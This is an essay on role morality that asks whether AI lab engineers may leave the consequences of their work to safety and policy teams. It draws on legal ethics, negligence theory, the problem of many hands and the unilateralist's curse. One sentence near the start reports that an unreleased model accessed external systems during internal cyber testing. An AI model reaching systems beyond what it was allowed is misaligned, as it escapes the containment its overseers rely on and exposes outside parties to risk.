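# Role Morality and Whether AI Builders Must Personally Weigh the Consequences of Their Work

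## The question and the concepts it needs

Role morality is the view that holding a position, such as lawyer or engineer, changes what a person morally must or may do. Philosophers have long debated it in connection with lawyers and public officials. It has become a practical matter at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), because many of their engineers and researchers rely on colleagues in policy, safety and legal departments to judge how the systems affect the world. Some employees have resigned over how their companies handle that judgement.

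Suppose a manager at such a company asks an engineer to change a language model's training method so that the model learns more from the same text. The manager adds that another team will decide whether the result is safe to release. The engineer's task is technical and has a clear measure of success, but the new method may improve many of the model's abilities at once, and some of them may be dangerous, such as finding flaws in other people's software. What does she still have to think about? She could decide that none of this is her business. Or she could ask whether the other team will test for the abilities her method is likely to add, whether anyone has explained the method to them, and what the model might do inside the company before anyone considers releasing it.

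She could give three answers. The first is that she may hand the judgement over entirely, because her job is to make the method work and report honestly how well it works, and the consequences are the responsibility of the people the company appointed to weigh them. The second is that she may hand it over only if the other team has actually received the task, has the facts, can stop the work, and is independent enough to do so; otherwise she must make the judgement herself. The third is that part of the judgement stays with her however good the other team is. The second and third answers are compatible, because delegation could require all four conditions and still leave part of the judgement with the engineer when all four are met.

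A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its builders are the engineers and researchers who make a model more capable or put it into use. Its policy and safety teams are the staff, committees and boards assigned to judge risks and decide on safeguards and release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its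 approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, an incident that a team ruling only on release would have had no occasion to consider.

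### Role duties and general duties

A role duty is a duty a person has because of a position she holds. The philosopher Michael Hardimon, whom Simmons (2012) quotes in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, defines it as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. On his definition, the role's function determines what the duty requires, and the duty's force "flows from the role". The engineer's role duties plausibly include doing the work she agreed to do, keeping the company's secrets and reporting her test results truthfully.

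A role in a large organisation also carries expectations that aren't in the job description. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, counts every norm at work in the organisation among the demands of a role, including informal norms of ambition, competitiveness or cost-cutting. In a lab, these norms would include an expectation of speed. She uses "organisation" only for bodies of more than 150 people, roughly the number with whom one person can keep up meaningful contact. Above that size, people deal with many colleagues as holders of a title, and because they divide the labour, nobody knows in detail what everyone else is doing. The engineer who hears that "another team" will decide may know little about that team beyond its name.

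General duties are the duties everyone has, whatever their job. The one most in question here is the duty to take care not to impose unreasonable risks on other people. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Douglas (2003) argues that scientists cannot shed general duties without losing much of their autonomy. She also describes how general duties combine with the duties of a role. Usually a role adds duties, as when a new parent takes on special responsibilities towards the child and keeps all their existing duties. Occasionally a role removes a general duty. A defence lawyer who learns from a client about a past crime has no obligation to report it, though on Douglas's account anyone else would. She explains that this works because the justice system has a rigid adversarial structure, in which uncovering the crime is somebody else's job.

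Role duties and general duties can also conflict. Collins describes a financial adviser who can pass probation only by steering clients into high-risk investments that are bad for them. Both the bank's demand and the adviser's duty to the clients are real. The conflict is harder for the engineer to see, because the people a more capable model might harm are not her clients and she will probably never meet them.

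### What "responsible" can mean

A person can be causally responsible for something without being morally responsible for it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, uses the example of a visitor who knocks over a valuable vase in someone's hall. The visitor is causally responsible because his movement helped to break the vase. Moral responsibility, in the sense of being open to blame, commonly also requires control and knowledge. If a child came running down the hall and threw him against the vase, he is not to blame, because he had no control. He is also not to blame if the owner had just put the vase behind a door that he then opened, because he could not have known it was there.

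Legal responsibility has its own rules. To convict the visitor of criminal damage in England, a prosecutor has to prove that he meant to cause damage or realised that he might. A visitor who was merely careless deserves some blame but has committed no crime. Greenberg, in *‘But What Does that Say About Me?’*, notes that negligence is only a limited ground of criminal liability and often has to be "gross", meaning very serious. Carelessness matters more in civil law, where an injured person sues for compensation. The law can also convict people who deserve no blame. Duff cites an English offence of polluting water that a person could commit without knowing, or having any reasonable way of knowing, what she was doing. He thinks such convictions unjust. So the engineer could deserve blame without breaking any law, and a finding of legal liability would not by itself prove a moral fault.

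Duff also separates having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it. Someone who drives into a neighbour's parked car owes the neighbour an explanation whether he swerved to avoid a small boy or a snail, but he escapes blame only if it was the boy. A builder who says "The safety team approved it" is likewise answering for a harm. She admits to a part in what happened and offers a reason why others should not blame her, and they can then examine how good the reason is.

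All of this concerns harm that has already occurred, but people also use the word "responsibility" about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the case of a person who sees someone drowning. It is her responsibility to jump in and attempt a rescue, and afterwards others may praise her for the rescue or blame her for refusing. An inquiry into a harmful AI release would look back and try to establish who did what, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. For the engineer in the example, nothing has gone wrong yet, and she has to work out what she ought to find out, say or do before she carries on. What people may fairly blame her for later depends in part on what she owed at the start.

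Even conscientious developers find it hard to foresee the consequences of their work in computing. The same encyclopedia entry notes that the designers of an automated decision system settle in advance how it will decide, rarely see the people it affects, and may have written its code years before. People also use technology in ways its designers did not foresee. The consequences of a general improvement in how a model learns are especially hard to foresee, because the improvement is not tied to any particular use.

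### Negligence and recklessness

Hardly anyone at a lab intends harm, so the duty of care mostly concerns unintended harm. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Doing and Deserving* (1970), distinguished two ways of failing in this duty, and Douglas adopts his definitions. A person is reckless if she knowingly creates an unreasonable risk to herself or others, and negligent if she "unknowingly but faultily creates such a risk."

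A driver who knows the danger of speeding through city streets is reckless if he does it for fun, but not if he is rushing a badly injured person to hospital, because that reason justifies the risk. Greenberg's example of negligence is a doctor who prescribes a medicine without finding out whether the patient is allergic to it. She does not know that she is putting the patient in danger, but she should have checked.

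The same act can be either negligent or reckless. Douglas gives the example of someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush, and the fire spreads beyond the property. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if he saw the risk and lit it anyway.

On Feinberg's account, a person can be negligent even after consciously weighing a risk, if they misjudge it through haste, wilful blindness to its size or bad judgement. It is harder to say what makes such a misjudgement a fault. The usual test is what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. Douglas suspects that this test is easier to apply to scientists than to the general public, because scientists routinely discuss the implications of their work with one another, so an outsider can establish what a scientist should have considered. The same would hold for AI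 builders to the extent that they discuss risks openly.

Philosophers disagree about why ignorance should ever count against a person. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that when someone breaks a vase and pleads "I just didn't think", most people accept the retort that he should have thought. Hart thought the retort was justified because the careless person had the normal mental capacities to notice the danger and a fair opportunity to use them. Greenberg replies that failing to use a capacity deserves blame only if it also shows ill will or too little good will towards others. Some writers doubt that people deserve blame for inadvertent harm at all. This disagreement matters more for a builder who forgot to ask a question than for one who avoided asking because she might not have liked the answer.

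Under Feinberg's definitions, the engineer in the running example is reckless if she knows that her method will probably give the model a dangerous ability, has no adequate reason for running the risk, and goes ahead. She is negligent if she does not know of the danger but would have known had she taken the care one can expect of a competent engineer. The definitions leave open whether relying on another team counts as taking care or failing to take it.

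### The problem of many hands

The engineer is one of many people whose work goes into the model. Others collected the data, built the computing systems, wrote the tests, read the results and signed the release. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this situation the problem of many hands, a term still in use. He was writing about the modern state, where many officials contribute to decisions in many different ways, so it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He described two usual responses: hierarchical responsibility, which puts the burden on whoever is at the top, and collective responsibility, which puts it on the group. He thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to examine what each person caused and how far each acted knowingly and freely.

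The standard example in software is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes including software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, since each failing might have been harmless without the others.

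*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes two forms of the problem of many hands. In the backward-looking form, something has gone wrong and nobody can tell who is responsible. In the forward-looking form, people need to act together to get something done. A lab could face both over the same model. Before release, each group may assume that another is checking for some danger, and after an accident, each can blame the others.

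Individuals can still be responsible despite this problem. Thompson (2017) returned to the subject in *Designing Responsibility*, with oil spills and bank failures in mind, and explained how to apply the ordinary tests of responsibility inside an organisation. Normally an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In a large organisation, under that test too many people would escape responsibility, because a colleague would often have done the same thing. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By that standard, the engineer's training method is a cause of what the model later does, even if a colleague would have found the same method a month later. But it is only one cause among many, and it does not make her morally responsible for the whole outcome.

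Ignorance and compulsion can excuse her, within limits. Ignorance does not excuse her if it is deliberate or negligent. Thompson adds that failing to foresee a particular mistake does not excuse an executive if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. People in organisations who plead compulsion by saying "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose which options they had. They still chose among those options, and a fair judgement has to specify what the options were.

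Even a complete list of individual faults can fall well short of the harm an organisation has done. Thompson therefore proposes naming people in advance to oversee an organisation's structure and to change it, or recommend changes, where necessary. If they fail, others will know whom to hold to account. These overseers need both knowledge and independence, which he concedes can conflict, because overseers learn most about an organisation from experience inside it and from friends who work there. A safety team that works alongside the engineer will understand her training method better than outsiders could, but may find it harder to tell her to stop.

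## When a role can excuse what would otherwise be wrong

An engineer who leaves the consequences of her method to a safety team is relying on her job to excuse her for helping to create a danger without asking how serious it is. Most people would be wrong to do that. Philosophers who study whether any job can provide such an excuse usually start with the criminal defence lawyer, because no other role has a better claim to one.

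### The defence lawyer

In 1973 Robert Garrow murdered a camper in upstate New York. He told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had also killed two teenagers, and where he had hidden the bodies. As Russell (2025) recounts in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, the lawyers went into the woods, confirmed the story and told nobody for months. The police were still investigating the disappearances, and victims' parents, some of whom knew Armani, begged him for information. The lawyers did hint to the prosecution that they could help with two unsolved murders in return for a lighter sentence, but the prosecution refused. After Garrow confessed at his trial and the jury convicted him, the lawyers admitted what they had known. They received hate mail and death threats. Belge was charged with failing to report a dead body but was not convicted, and the judge praised his commitment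 to his obligations as an attorney.

A neighbour who found the bodies and kept quiet would have had no excuse, but lawyers claim one under what legal ethicists call the standard conception of their role. According to *Philosophical Legal Ethics* (Luban and Wendel, 2017), this conception generally has three principles. The first is that the lawyer pursues the client's lawful interests zealously, and the second is that she takes no side on whether the client's aims are morally good. The third, which an engineer would want for herself, exempts the lawyer from moral criticism for having helped someone else do wrong.

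Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and civil rights lawyer, opened the modern debate in 1975. He worried that the role makes a lawyer "at best systematically amoral and at worst more than occasionally immoral" towards everyone except the client. He called the general pattern role-differentiated behaviour, in which a person in a role puts aside considerations, especially moral ones, that would otherwise be relevant or even decisive. The lawyer becomes, in his words, an "amoral technician", whose skills are available to clients whatever their purposes. The examples in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25 Wasserstrom, “Lawyers as Professionals”* are mostly ordinary. A lawyer draws up a will that disinherits the client's children because they are anti-war activists, or helps a rich client use a tax loophole that the lawyer thinks should not exist.

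Wasserstrom put the burden of proof on anyone who defends conduct that would be wrong outside the role. He thought criminal defence met that burden because losing one's liberty is serious, the state has vast resources for prosecution, and punishment may not be right even for the guilty. He also considered it important that a trial has an opposing side. He doubted that these reasons apply to wills, taxes and company law.

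Wasserstrom also worried about how the role affects the lawyer. Lee (2010), in *Roles and Moral Irrelevance*, quotes him on the lawyer's "required indifference to a wide variety of ends and consequences". Wasserstrom suspected that years of such indifference weaken a lawyer's sense of moral boundaries, and had in mind the many lawyers involved in the Watergate scandal. His examples of role-differentiated people included the scientist who expands human knowledge without considering its uses, a view of science that Douglas rejects.

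Goldman (1980), in *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics*, asked whether professionals need special moral principles or only the ones that apply to private individuals. He called a role "strongly differentiated" if the person holding it may or must ignore or discount considerations that would otherwise be morally overriding. In a weakly differentiated role, a doctor owes her patients things that a passer-by does not, but she weighs those duties against everything else, as anyone would. Russell reads Goldman as concluding that roles are not strongly differentiated. A review essay on the book in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence* (1982) found his argument for a common moral framework unconvincing.

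Whoever is right about that, the distinction helps because people can easily slide from the weak claim, "I owe my employer good work," to the strong one, "I need not consider who might get hurt." The weak claim is true, but the strong one needs an argument.

### Luban's chain of reasons

The legal philosopher David Luban proposed a test for such arguments in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). Anyone who uses a role to excuse an act must show that a duty of the role requires the act, that the role needs the duty, that an institution needs the role, and that the institution does enough good to justify the role, the duty and the act. In the Garrow case, the duty of confidentiality required silence about the bodies. Defence lawyers need that duty because clients would tell them very little without trust. Adversarial trials need defence lawyers, and these trials protect individuals against a state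 that can imprison them.

The act gets whatever weight it has from the good that the institution does, so one weak link in the justification leaves the act with little support. Luban, as quoted by Russell, thought it "rather obvious" that an act essential to a marginal institution is itself only marginally important.

An institution can also be important without needing the act. Luban and Wendel discuss the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections and sterilised thousands of women. When women sued, the manufacturer's lawyers asked them graphic questions about sex and hygiene, and wanted the names of all their sexual partners other than their husbands. The lawyers argued that the answers might reveal another cause of the infections, and the judge let them ask. Luban and Wendel think the real purpose was to intimidate the women, many of whom dropped their cases. The manufacturer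 was entitled to a defence, but it is hard to believe that defending it required these questions.

The chain of justification can also fail at a higher step. Luban argued that organisations should lose the privilege that keeps their communications with lawyers secret, because they have no human dignity for it to protect and because it helps companies cover things up. He thought this was one of the strongest arguments in his book, and later remarked that nobody had even bothered to criticise it.

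Luban found only a weak, pragmatic justification for using the adversary system as an excuse. A judge learns from hearing the best legal argument for each side, but in disputes about facts, each lawyer must keep the client's secrets and try to discredit the opponent's evidence, even evidence the lawyer knows to be true. Luban and Wendel point out that no sane person choosing between two jobs would hire lawyers to argue for each using every trick, including hiding important facts. Nor can anyone measure how often trials get the facts wrong, because the truth stays hidden when a trial fails to uncover it.

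Criminal defence nevertheless passes the test on Luban's own account. Wasserman (1990) explains in *Review Essay—Lawyers and Justice* that Luban thought a strongly justified criminal defence could license acts that conflict with common morality. Russell and other critics doubt that the test gives this result. Luban asked whether the damage to the institution's mission from breaking the duty in a particular case would outweigh the good. Garrow's lawyers could have sent the police an anonymous tip, which would have done negligible damage to criminal justice and told the parents where their children were. The test therefore implies that the lawyers should have betrayed their client, but Luban did not believe this. He later revised the test so that only particularly strong reasons could defeat a role duty, but Russell doubts that the revision fits the original idea.

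### The executioner of Paris

In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) used the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, executioner of Paris, to test how far a role can excuse the person who holds it. Sanson took the post in 1778, after his family had held it for about a century. According to The Paris Review, he operated the city's guillotine throughout the 1790s. He worked for the king, the republic that beheaded the king, Danton's followers, Robespierre and the people who overthrew Robespierre, and he often executed his former employers.

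MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”* lays out Applbaum's exchange between Sanson and Louis-Sébastien Mercier, a Parisian writer who regards Sanson as little better than a hired killer. Sanson argues that the courts decide the sentences and he carries them out. Letting his own opinion of each sentence interfere, he says, would replace the rule of law with arbitrariness. Mercier answers that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. Sanson then asks how anyone can approve of capital punishment and condemn the man who performs it. He also refuses to choose which sentences to carry out, because he says that killing only the people he personally condemned would make him an assassin.

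Sanson's last argument is redescription, the claim that a role turns one kind of act into another. He says many vengeful citizens were ready to kill Robespierre, but only Sanson could execute him. He is right that some acts exist only within a practice, as a home run exists only in baseball. But according to Luban and Wendel, Applbaum replies that the old description still applies. A home run that goes through a nearby window still breaks the window. An engineer who "improves data efficiency" may also have made a model better at breaking into computers. Both descriptions are true, and choosing the technical one doesn't settle what she may do.

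Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, also examines other defences, including consent, fair play, good outcomes and legitimate authority, and concludes that they are weaker than people suppose. Consent allows boxers to hit each other, but it covers only those who have agreed to take part, and the people Sanson beheaded had not. Sanson can argue instead that he acts in the public's name and at its direction. Mercier accepts this and concludes that the public should disapprove of capital punishment because the practice turns men into killers.

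Fair play is the idea that people who benefit from a shared scheme owe it to one another to follow its rules. This could explain why a lawyer should not cheat other lawyers. It does much less to justify harming outsiders, especially those who never chose to join the scheme and get little from it. An engineer who points out that every lab takes the same risks therefore has a reply to rival labs but none to the people who bear those risks.

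Sanson's defence is stronger when he appeals to results. He says that without an official executioner there would be vigilante justice, and that a state that wants order has to keep a monopoly on violence. This defence commits him to executing innocent people if a court has condemned them, which he accepts. It also depends on whether serving each new regime in France really did keep order.

Sanson's appeal to authority has a similar weakness. He cannot rely on the principle that whatever the law requires is good, because Mercier denies it. Sanson also admits that he would resign if the state became so unstable that carrying out its orders no longer brought stability. He therefore has to judge for himself whether the state still deserves his services, though he refuses to make that judgement afresh for each sentence he is told to carry out.

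An engineer might find this compromise attractive. She could decide whether her lab judges risk well enough, and then do her work without reopening the question for every task. But she would have to notice when the arrangement changed, as happened repeatedly with Sanson's employers. She might also have to try to improve it, since Collins thinks a role can oblige someone to change what it demands.

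Applbaum holds that institutions and their roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. According to Russell, however, he accepts that a role can oblige someone to do what would otherwise be merely permissible. It can also give her a reason strong enough to outweigh the reasons against an act, though Applbaum doubts that this happens often. The engineer's contract can therefore oblige her to spend her week on one training method rather than another, but it would not ordinarily permit her to impose an unreasonable risk on strangers.

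Applbaum resists comparing Sanson with Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer whom Hannah Arendt portrayed as unable to think from anyone else's standpoint. Sanson could see what he was doing, and he was so notorious that he kept having to explain himself. An engineer has neither safeguard, because she sees test scores rather than the effects of her work, and hardly anyone outside the company knows her name.

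### The case for setting reasons aside

Roles account for many of the duties people have, though critics can make every role look like an evasion. Michael Hardimon's 1994 article *Role Obligations*, which PhilPeople summarises, argues that such duties are central to morality. Hardimon rejected the simple view that people acquire a job's duties just by signing on for it, which he thought left out something vital. Simmons replies that a better version of that view is true. Their dispute makes little difference to an engineer who chose her job, since on either account she has real obligations to do it.

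Hardimon, however, denies that role obligations are comprehensive, so an engineer who fulfilled all of hers might still not have done everything she ought to do. Moreau agrees in *Morality and Role Obligations*, and adds that an obligation is a genuine moral one only if it is consistent with respect for everyone's life as equally valuable. She also thinks that an obligation can still leave something owed when other reasons outweigh it. An engineer who rightly refused a task might still owe her colleagues an explanation and some help rearranging the work.

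Defenders of the lawyer's detachment go further than Hardimon. Charles Fried compared the lawyer to a friend, who may favour one person's interests over other people's. If the legal system then produces a bad outcome, he wrote, "the wrong is wholly institutional". One critic replied that people who adopt a friend's interests as their own become responsible for those interests.

Later writers, including Tim Dare and Bradley Wendel, based the argument on politics instead of friendship. Citizens disagree deeply about right and wrong, and they make laws so that they can live together anyway. A lawyer who routinely turned away clients because she disliked their aims would be imposing her own morality on them. Wasserstrom had already considered the objection that letting lawyers do this would replace democracy with an "oligarchy of lawyers". One can make a similar argument about AI, since few people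 would want a small group of unelected engineers to decide, each by private conviction, what everyone else may use.

Wendel's version has a condition, though. He thinks lawyers owe fidelity to the law, not to whatever the client wants, which matters most when they give advice in private. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US government lawyers wrote secret opinions approving torture by the CIA. Luban and Wendel argue that these lawyers gave the president and the agency the answer they wanted, when their job was to say what the law required. A lawyer who does this undermines the institution that is supposed to justify her detachment. An engineer would do the same if she left a decision to the safety team and then played down what her method might add to the model.

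Nuclear safety provides the most persuasive example of a role that rightly narrows someone's judgement. In November 2007 inspectors found that a reactor at Chalk River in Ontario lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators for its cooling pumps. The reactor was one of a handful in the world that made the isotopes hospitals need for scans and cancer treatment. Linda Keen, the head of Canada's nuclear regulator, kept it closed while hospitals ran short of isotopes. She put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit in international standards, and said that her commission had no authority to consider isotopes. Parliament passed an emergency law to restart the reactor, and the government dismissed her.

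Russell thinks that Parliament was right to reopen the reactor and that Keen was right to refuse. He explains this with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van. The soldier should obey even if he thinks the order unwise, but he should refuse an order to torture the tradesman, because his duty to obey does not exclude the objection to torture. On Russell's view, a legitimate role likewise excludes some reasons but not others.

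Keen could safely ignore the isotopes because Parliament knew about them, had the job of weighing them against the danger, and could overrule her. Russell says we might judge the case differently if lawmakers had been unable to act in time. Keen's filter also protected safety, which other people are likely to undervalue. An engineer who thought only about capability would instead be protecting what her company is least likely to neglect.

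Keen also differs from the engineer because she believed that her role forbade her to consider isotopes. Russell contrasts her with Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking* (2005), whose role at most permits him to disregard the health of smokers. Naylor could do his job differently, so people can fairly criticise him for how he uses the permission, just as they can criticise someone who uses free speech to be obnoxious. The engineer is closer to Naylor, because nothing about improving a training method forbids her to ask what the model will be able to do afterwards.

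### A commercial engineer has no opposing party and no judge

Suppose the engineer finishes her training method without asking what dangerous abilities it might add, and defends herself with Luban's test. She says her duty is to do the work her manager assigns and leave the consequences to the safety team. She argues that this duty is part of an engineer's role, that the lab needs engineers, and that its models do people a great deal of good. People could dispute how much good the models do, but suppose for now that she is right, and that the lab could not do this good without her.

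The doubtful link is between the engineer's role and a duty to disregard consequences. A defence lawyer needs something like this duty, because if she weighed whether her client deserved to go free, he would have nobody on his side. A prosecutor with the state's resources and a judge who works for neither side make up for her one-sidedness. But an engineer can build a good training method while thinking about what it might do, and her company has plenty of other people who want a more capable model.

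A lab also has nothing quite like the prosecutor or the judge. The safety team comes closest to an opposing party, but it works for the same company, and the company's leadership may be free to reject its advice, as OpenAI's was under the 2025 framework. Rival labs compete for customers and talent, which gives them no reason to speak for the people a model might harm.

A company could try to create the missing parts by giving the safety team resources to match the engineers' and letting a body independent of both decide on release. That would make the link much stronger, because someone else would be arguing for caution before a body able to impose it. But Luban's doubts about adversarial fact-finding would apply to such a company with some force. The engineers know things about their methods that no one else does, and a contest would tempt them to withhold unfavorable facts.

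The comparison with defence lawyers is also weaker because Garrow's victims were already dead, whereas the harm from an AI model is still to come. The American Bar Association's current confidentiality rules let lawyers disclose information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Most risks from a new training method are far less certain. But the engineer can ask a colleague which tests the safety team plans to run without betraying anyone's confidence, so she needs much less reason to ask than a lawyer needs to disclose.

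Perhaps the engineer should compare herself with people in business instead. The philosopher Joseph Heath, whose work Russell discusses, argues that they may set aside much of ordinary morality because competition makes markets efficient. A manager may cut prices even if it ruins a family shop, but may not agree with rivals to keep prices high, since that would defeat the purpose of having a market. This defence does not obviously cover the engineer's case. Economists regard a risk to people outside a transaction, who neither agreed to the risk nor are paid for bearing it, as a standard market failure. Heath's own reasoning therefore seems to require her to take that risk into account.

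She might also say that making models more capable is good in itself, like curing disease. In an extract in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, Wasserstrom says that trying to cure disease is good in itself but trying to win every lawsuit is not. A general improvement in training looks more like winning lawsuits, because its value depends on what the model learns to do and who uses it.

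Philosophical argument can rule out some of the engineer's excuses. A job title, an accurate technical description of her work, and the fact that rivals do the same are not enough to justify an unreasonable risk. Argument can also show that a better excuse would require someone else to have taken up the considerations she sets aside. Whether anyone at her lab has done so is a question of fact. She would have to know what the safety team understands about her method, and whether it can still say no when a release date is close. It is also a question of fact whether many engineers using their own judgement would catch dangers the team missed or mostly raise false alarms, and whether a role gradually narrows what people notice, as Wasserstrom worried. He cited the Watergate lawyers as an example but had not measured the effect.

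## Arguments for and against leaving consequences to others

An engineer may have an ordinary reason to leave consequences to someone else, such as that the other person is better at judging them. She then doesn't need the defence lawyer's excuse. People often rely on one another's judgment, as when a hospital pharmacist fills a prescription without diagnosing the patient again.

### Expertise, mandate and freedom

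The engineer in the running example probably lacks much of the knowledge she would need to judge the consequences of her work. Finding out whether a model can break into computer networks requires testing it against real software flaws, and finding out whether it could help a poisoner requires an understanding of toxicology. Her training method is also only one of many changes in the next model, and a team that tests the finished model can see their combined effect. If every engineer tried to repeat that team's work in spare hours, the lab would get hundreds of shallow assessments. She also has reason to distrust her own conclusions, because she has spent months on the method and wants the lab to use it.

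Another argument, like the one about an oligarchy of lawyers, is that nobody elected the engineer. Edward Teller gave a similar reason in 1945 for not signing a petition by fellow scientists about the atomic bomb. The argument is strong against an engineer who secretly weakens a model because she dislikes its likely customers, but weak against one who only asks questions. It also applies to her employers, since nobody elected the safety team or the chief executive either. When she defers to them, the decision moves to people with more information and authority inside the company, but the public still has no say.

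Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, went further in 1947. In a passage that Douglas quotes, he wrote that in trying to understand nature "man can dare to accept no handicaps", and that artificial limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter were "unthinkable". Douglas reads him as wanting scientists to be free to choose the direction of their work and free from having to consider its possible effects outside science. He thought the resulting knowledge so valuable that society should give up its other claims on them. This argument gives little support to a commercial engineer, since her manager chooses her projects and her company keeps many of the results secret.

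### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave a mathematical reason for deferring to others, which holds even when everyone involved means well. (This Douglas is Thomas Douglas, not Heather Douglas, who answered Bridgman.)

Suppose ten researchers know of a technique that would do more harm than good if it became public, and any of them can disclose it alone. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that disclosure would be beneficial, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one discloses it is then about 65%. With twenty researchers, it is about 88%. For N people who each err independently with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

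In this example, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of many estimates is likely to be too high, even if nobody is selfish or unusually foolish. Bostrom and colleagues named the effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. One of their historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two for hunting in 1859.

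Their examples don't include AI labs, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose five labs are each considering a kind of model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it worth building. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This assumes that the labs err independently, but labs that read the same research and hire one another's staff will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always erred together, the chance would be only 20%. However, labs also have a financial incentive to conclude that a model is worth building, so each lab's chance of wrongly doing so may be well above 20%.

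An engineer who defers to her lab addresses the unilateralist's curse within the company but not between companies. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises between nations, because if everyone defers to national laws, the most optimistic nation determines the outcome.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" proposes several remedies. People can pool their information and reasoning. They can also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but each of two people should act only on an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and each of four only on an estimate of at least 1. A third option is to "comply in action, defy in thought" by letting a group or an institution decide.

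That slogan matters for the engineer because she can defer in action and still judge for herself. Suppose the ten researchers vote, and disclose only if at least six are in favour. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong disclosure falls from 65% to about 0.015%. But the vote works only because all ten have formed their own view. If nine of them simply adopt the tenth's view, the chance of a wrong disclosure rises to 10%. The curse is a good reason for her not to publish the company's secrets on her own judgement, but it is not a reason to stop forming one.

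The result of a vote also depends on who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Leaving them out biases the vote towards people who liked the idea. For example, a staff vote at a frontier lab would leave out researchers who refuse to work there because they think the models are too dangerous to build.

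Conversely, if any of ten people could veto a good project, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 65% of the time. This is a fair worry about sabotage. But an ordinary engineer who raises a concern has no veto and still has to persuade someone, so a false alarm may take up a few hours of a colleague's time.

Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the objection that people who acted alone have done a lot of good in history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most of his peers with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have backed Ellsberg. They also accept that where people are already too deferential, more deference would make things worse. *The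 Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply to the paper, observes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. An engineer whose salary and friendships depend on the lab is already under pressure to go along, so she may need the warning against acting alone less than an independent scientist.

### Douglas's reply

Bridgman wanted scientists to leave the consequences of their work to someone else. Douglas replied that a role reduces a person's general duties only where a surrounding structure assigns those duties to another person, as a criminal trial does for the defence lawyer. Douglas argued that science has no such structure.

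She first disputes that knowledge outranks everything else. If it did, parents would willingly submit their children to biochemical experiments, since controlled tests on people may be the only way to fully understand what a chemical does to the body. Parents would refuse, so knowledge is one good among several, and somebody has to weigh it against the others.

That somebody could be an outsider who controls how people apply a discovery. But Douglas argues that many important choices come earlier, when scientists adjust a method, classify their data or decide what a result means. The published report may not show that they made a choice. AI engineers constantly make similar choices. The engineer in the example might dismiss an odd test result as noise, or pick training data that happens to teach the model about breaking into computers. The safety team would test the resulting model, perhaps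 without learning that she had an alternative.

Sometimes only the people doing the work can see a danger. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, scientists on the project worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. One of them, Hans Bethe, investigated and found that this was impossible. Douglas asks who else could have foreseen the problem and ruled it out.

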